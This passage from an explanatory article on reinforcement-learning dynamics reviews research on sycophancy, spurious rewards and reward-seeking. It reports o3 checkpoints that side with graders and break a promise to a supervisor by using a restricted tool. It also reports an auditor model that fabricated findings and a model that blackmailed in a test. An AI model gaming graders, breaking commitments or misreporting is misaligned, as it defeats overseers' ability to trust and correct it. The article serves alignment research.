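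$$\Delta T \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta T \cdot \nabla_\theta J$$

on the same prompts. The trait spreads if the weight changes that would raise it overlap with those that raise the reward. They may overlap because the trait helps to earn reward, or only because the same weights produce both.

In their main language-model test, Soubki and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, then measured how much a wrong suggestion changed the model's answers. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion.

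For a model that is weak at arithmetic, copying the suggestion in this experiment was a shortcut that earned more reward than guessing. With four options, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, while copying a suggestion that is right half the time succeeds 50% of the time.

### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

A reward can also track nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, in runs that differed only in the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

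| Reward | Which responses earned a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | those matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | those matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | those matching a common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a random half | 21.4 |
| Format | those with anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

The incorrect reward still contains some useful information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reasoning that leads to them is mostly sound. They also suggest that a response can match a label only if it ends with a readable answer.

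With a random reward, the plain policy gradient is zero on average, but GRPO's clipping biases it. Suppose GRPO caps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one at 1.2. Once a token passes the cap, a positive advantage no longer raises its probability, but a negative one still lowers it. A token that starts at 1% reaches the cap at 1.2%, but one that starts at 90% never can, because its probability would have to be 108%. Random updates therefore tend to push unlikely tokens back down after a chance rise, while likely tokens can keep rising.

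To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, two of which made a single update per round of sampling. None of these runs reproduced the steady improvement within 650 steps. With other random seeds, accuracy without clipping rose in some runs and fell in others. The paper's February 2026 revision gives clipping as its main explanation.

#### Habits from pretraining

Making a model's existing behaviour more frequent helps only if that behaviour is good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, though it could not run the code and made up its output. It got 60.9% of those responses right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses containing code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points,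 roughly half the actual gain.

A prompt can produce a similar shift. When Shao and colleagues made every response begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python, the untrained model's accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

This helps explain why spurious rewards nearly always failed on Llama and OLMo models, which either didn't write code or did worse with it. The OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers.

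Code is only part of the explanation. When the researchers withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH. They suggest that training may also have reduced repetition.

#### Later explanations

Other researchers have proposed memorised answers as the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to contamination of Qwen's pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate memorised shortcuts. It traces these shortcuts inside the model using questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The paper treats these questions as leaked, but its test would also select questions the model got right merely because it had stopped repeating itself.

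Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems partly fit the memorisation account. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that don't appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. It concludes that clipped updates on random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, which is closer to Shao and colleagues' explanation. Its choice of training problems doesn't rule out the possibility that memorised test problems contributed to the gains.

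The starting score is also open to question. In a review of papers claiming gains from RL, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the same model before RL with a few examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could substantially raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy.

An improvement therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything from the reward. In this experiment, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, and that difference is better evidence of what the reward's information added than the full 29.1-point gain. But a single random run is a poor control, because results vary widely between runs and between models, as they also did in Mao and colleagues' experiments.

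### Measuring reward-seeking

One strategy that earns reward on many tasks is to work out what the grader (the program or model that scores the response) will reward, and then do that. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, a model with this strategy behaves just like one that follows their intentions, so both earn the same reward.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them. For one copy, the documents said that graders reward a coding style $f$ while users prefer the opposite style. For the other, they said the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

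$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{users prefer } f)$$

where each rate is the share of valid responses in style $f$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers also ran versions with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law in place of users.

The two parties' preferences need to conflict because, when the documents in early tests described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. The researchers put the preferences in training documents instead of the prompt because a capable model may recognise a preference stated there as a test.

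They applied the method to checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over three coding styles and 14 coding evaluations, grew from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task then turned out to require it.

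| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when graders reward finishing | Broke it when graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to this 87% rate before it read any documents, so it didn't learn this from the documents. It mostly stopped when it learned that graders reward honesty.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose aims they knew. They fine-tuned three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the party it had been trained to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Another model trained to cheat, based on Kimi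 K2.5, changed much less. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), acknowledges that unnoticed differences between the sets of documents could still favour one party.

The trend may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and didn't find the effect.

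#### Why varied training might favour it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It is meant to let researchers test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about such changes. *Physics of RL*, for example, hypothesizes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

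The toy model gives a rough idea of why. Suppose each of $n$ training environments has its own trick, which the model initially uses 1% of the time, while a general strategy of pleasing the grader works in all of them but is initially used only 0.1% of the time. If the environments share a fixed number of rollouts equally, each trick is reinforced only by its own environment's rollouts, in proportion to $0.01/n$. The general strategy is reinforced by rollouts in every environment, in proportion to 0.001, so it grows faster than any single trick when there are more than ten environments. If the general strategy started at 0.01% instead, there would have to be more than a hundred environments.

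*Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a more detailed toy model. The more varied the training, the rarer reward-seeking can be at the start and still dominate. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. These results come from toy models and assume that the general strategy earns as much reward as the specialised ones.

### What SFT copies instead

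SFT has no checker, so it doesn't reward the model for discovering an exploit that the demonstrator never used. In the toy model, the SFT gradient on the exploit logit is the demonstrator's rate of using the exploit minus the model's. If the demonstrator uses the exploit in 5% of examples, SFT moves the model's rate towards 5%, where the gradient is zero.

The model picks up the demonstrator's flaws, and they can be hard to filter out. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini trained with SFT but not RL. They traced two of them, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario, largely to the model that wrote the training responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed these traits, but dropping those prompts from the training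 data did not.

SFT on a model's own successes has the weakness of RL here, because the checker decides which responses count as successes.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most direct remedy is to change the scoring so that it no longer rewards the exploit. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor model to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. The reward was more robust when a judge compared two investigations of the same target.

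The auditor also needed practice on harmless targets, where a false alarm loses reward. With half the training on such targets, it scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false positives. Its audit quality score was 72.7, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model.

Training on a broader range of examples may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those too. Højmark and colleagues mention inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions to narrow the gap between intended and rewarded behaviour. This partly helps, but can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere. They recommend checking for reward-seeking during training as well as after release.

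Developers can also reward the traits they want. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate an OpenAI result by using GRPO to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios. After 100 steps, GPT-OSS-20B did better on those traits in new domains and on separate alignment tests. It was also less affected by prompts that assigned it a harmful persona. The results were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien attribute this mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.
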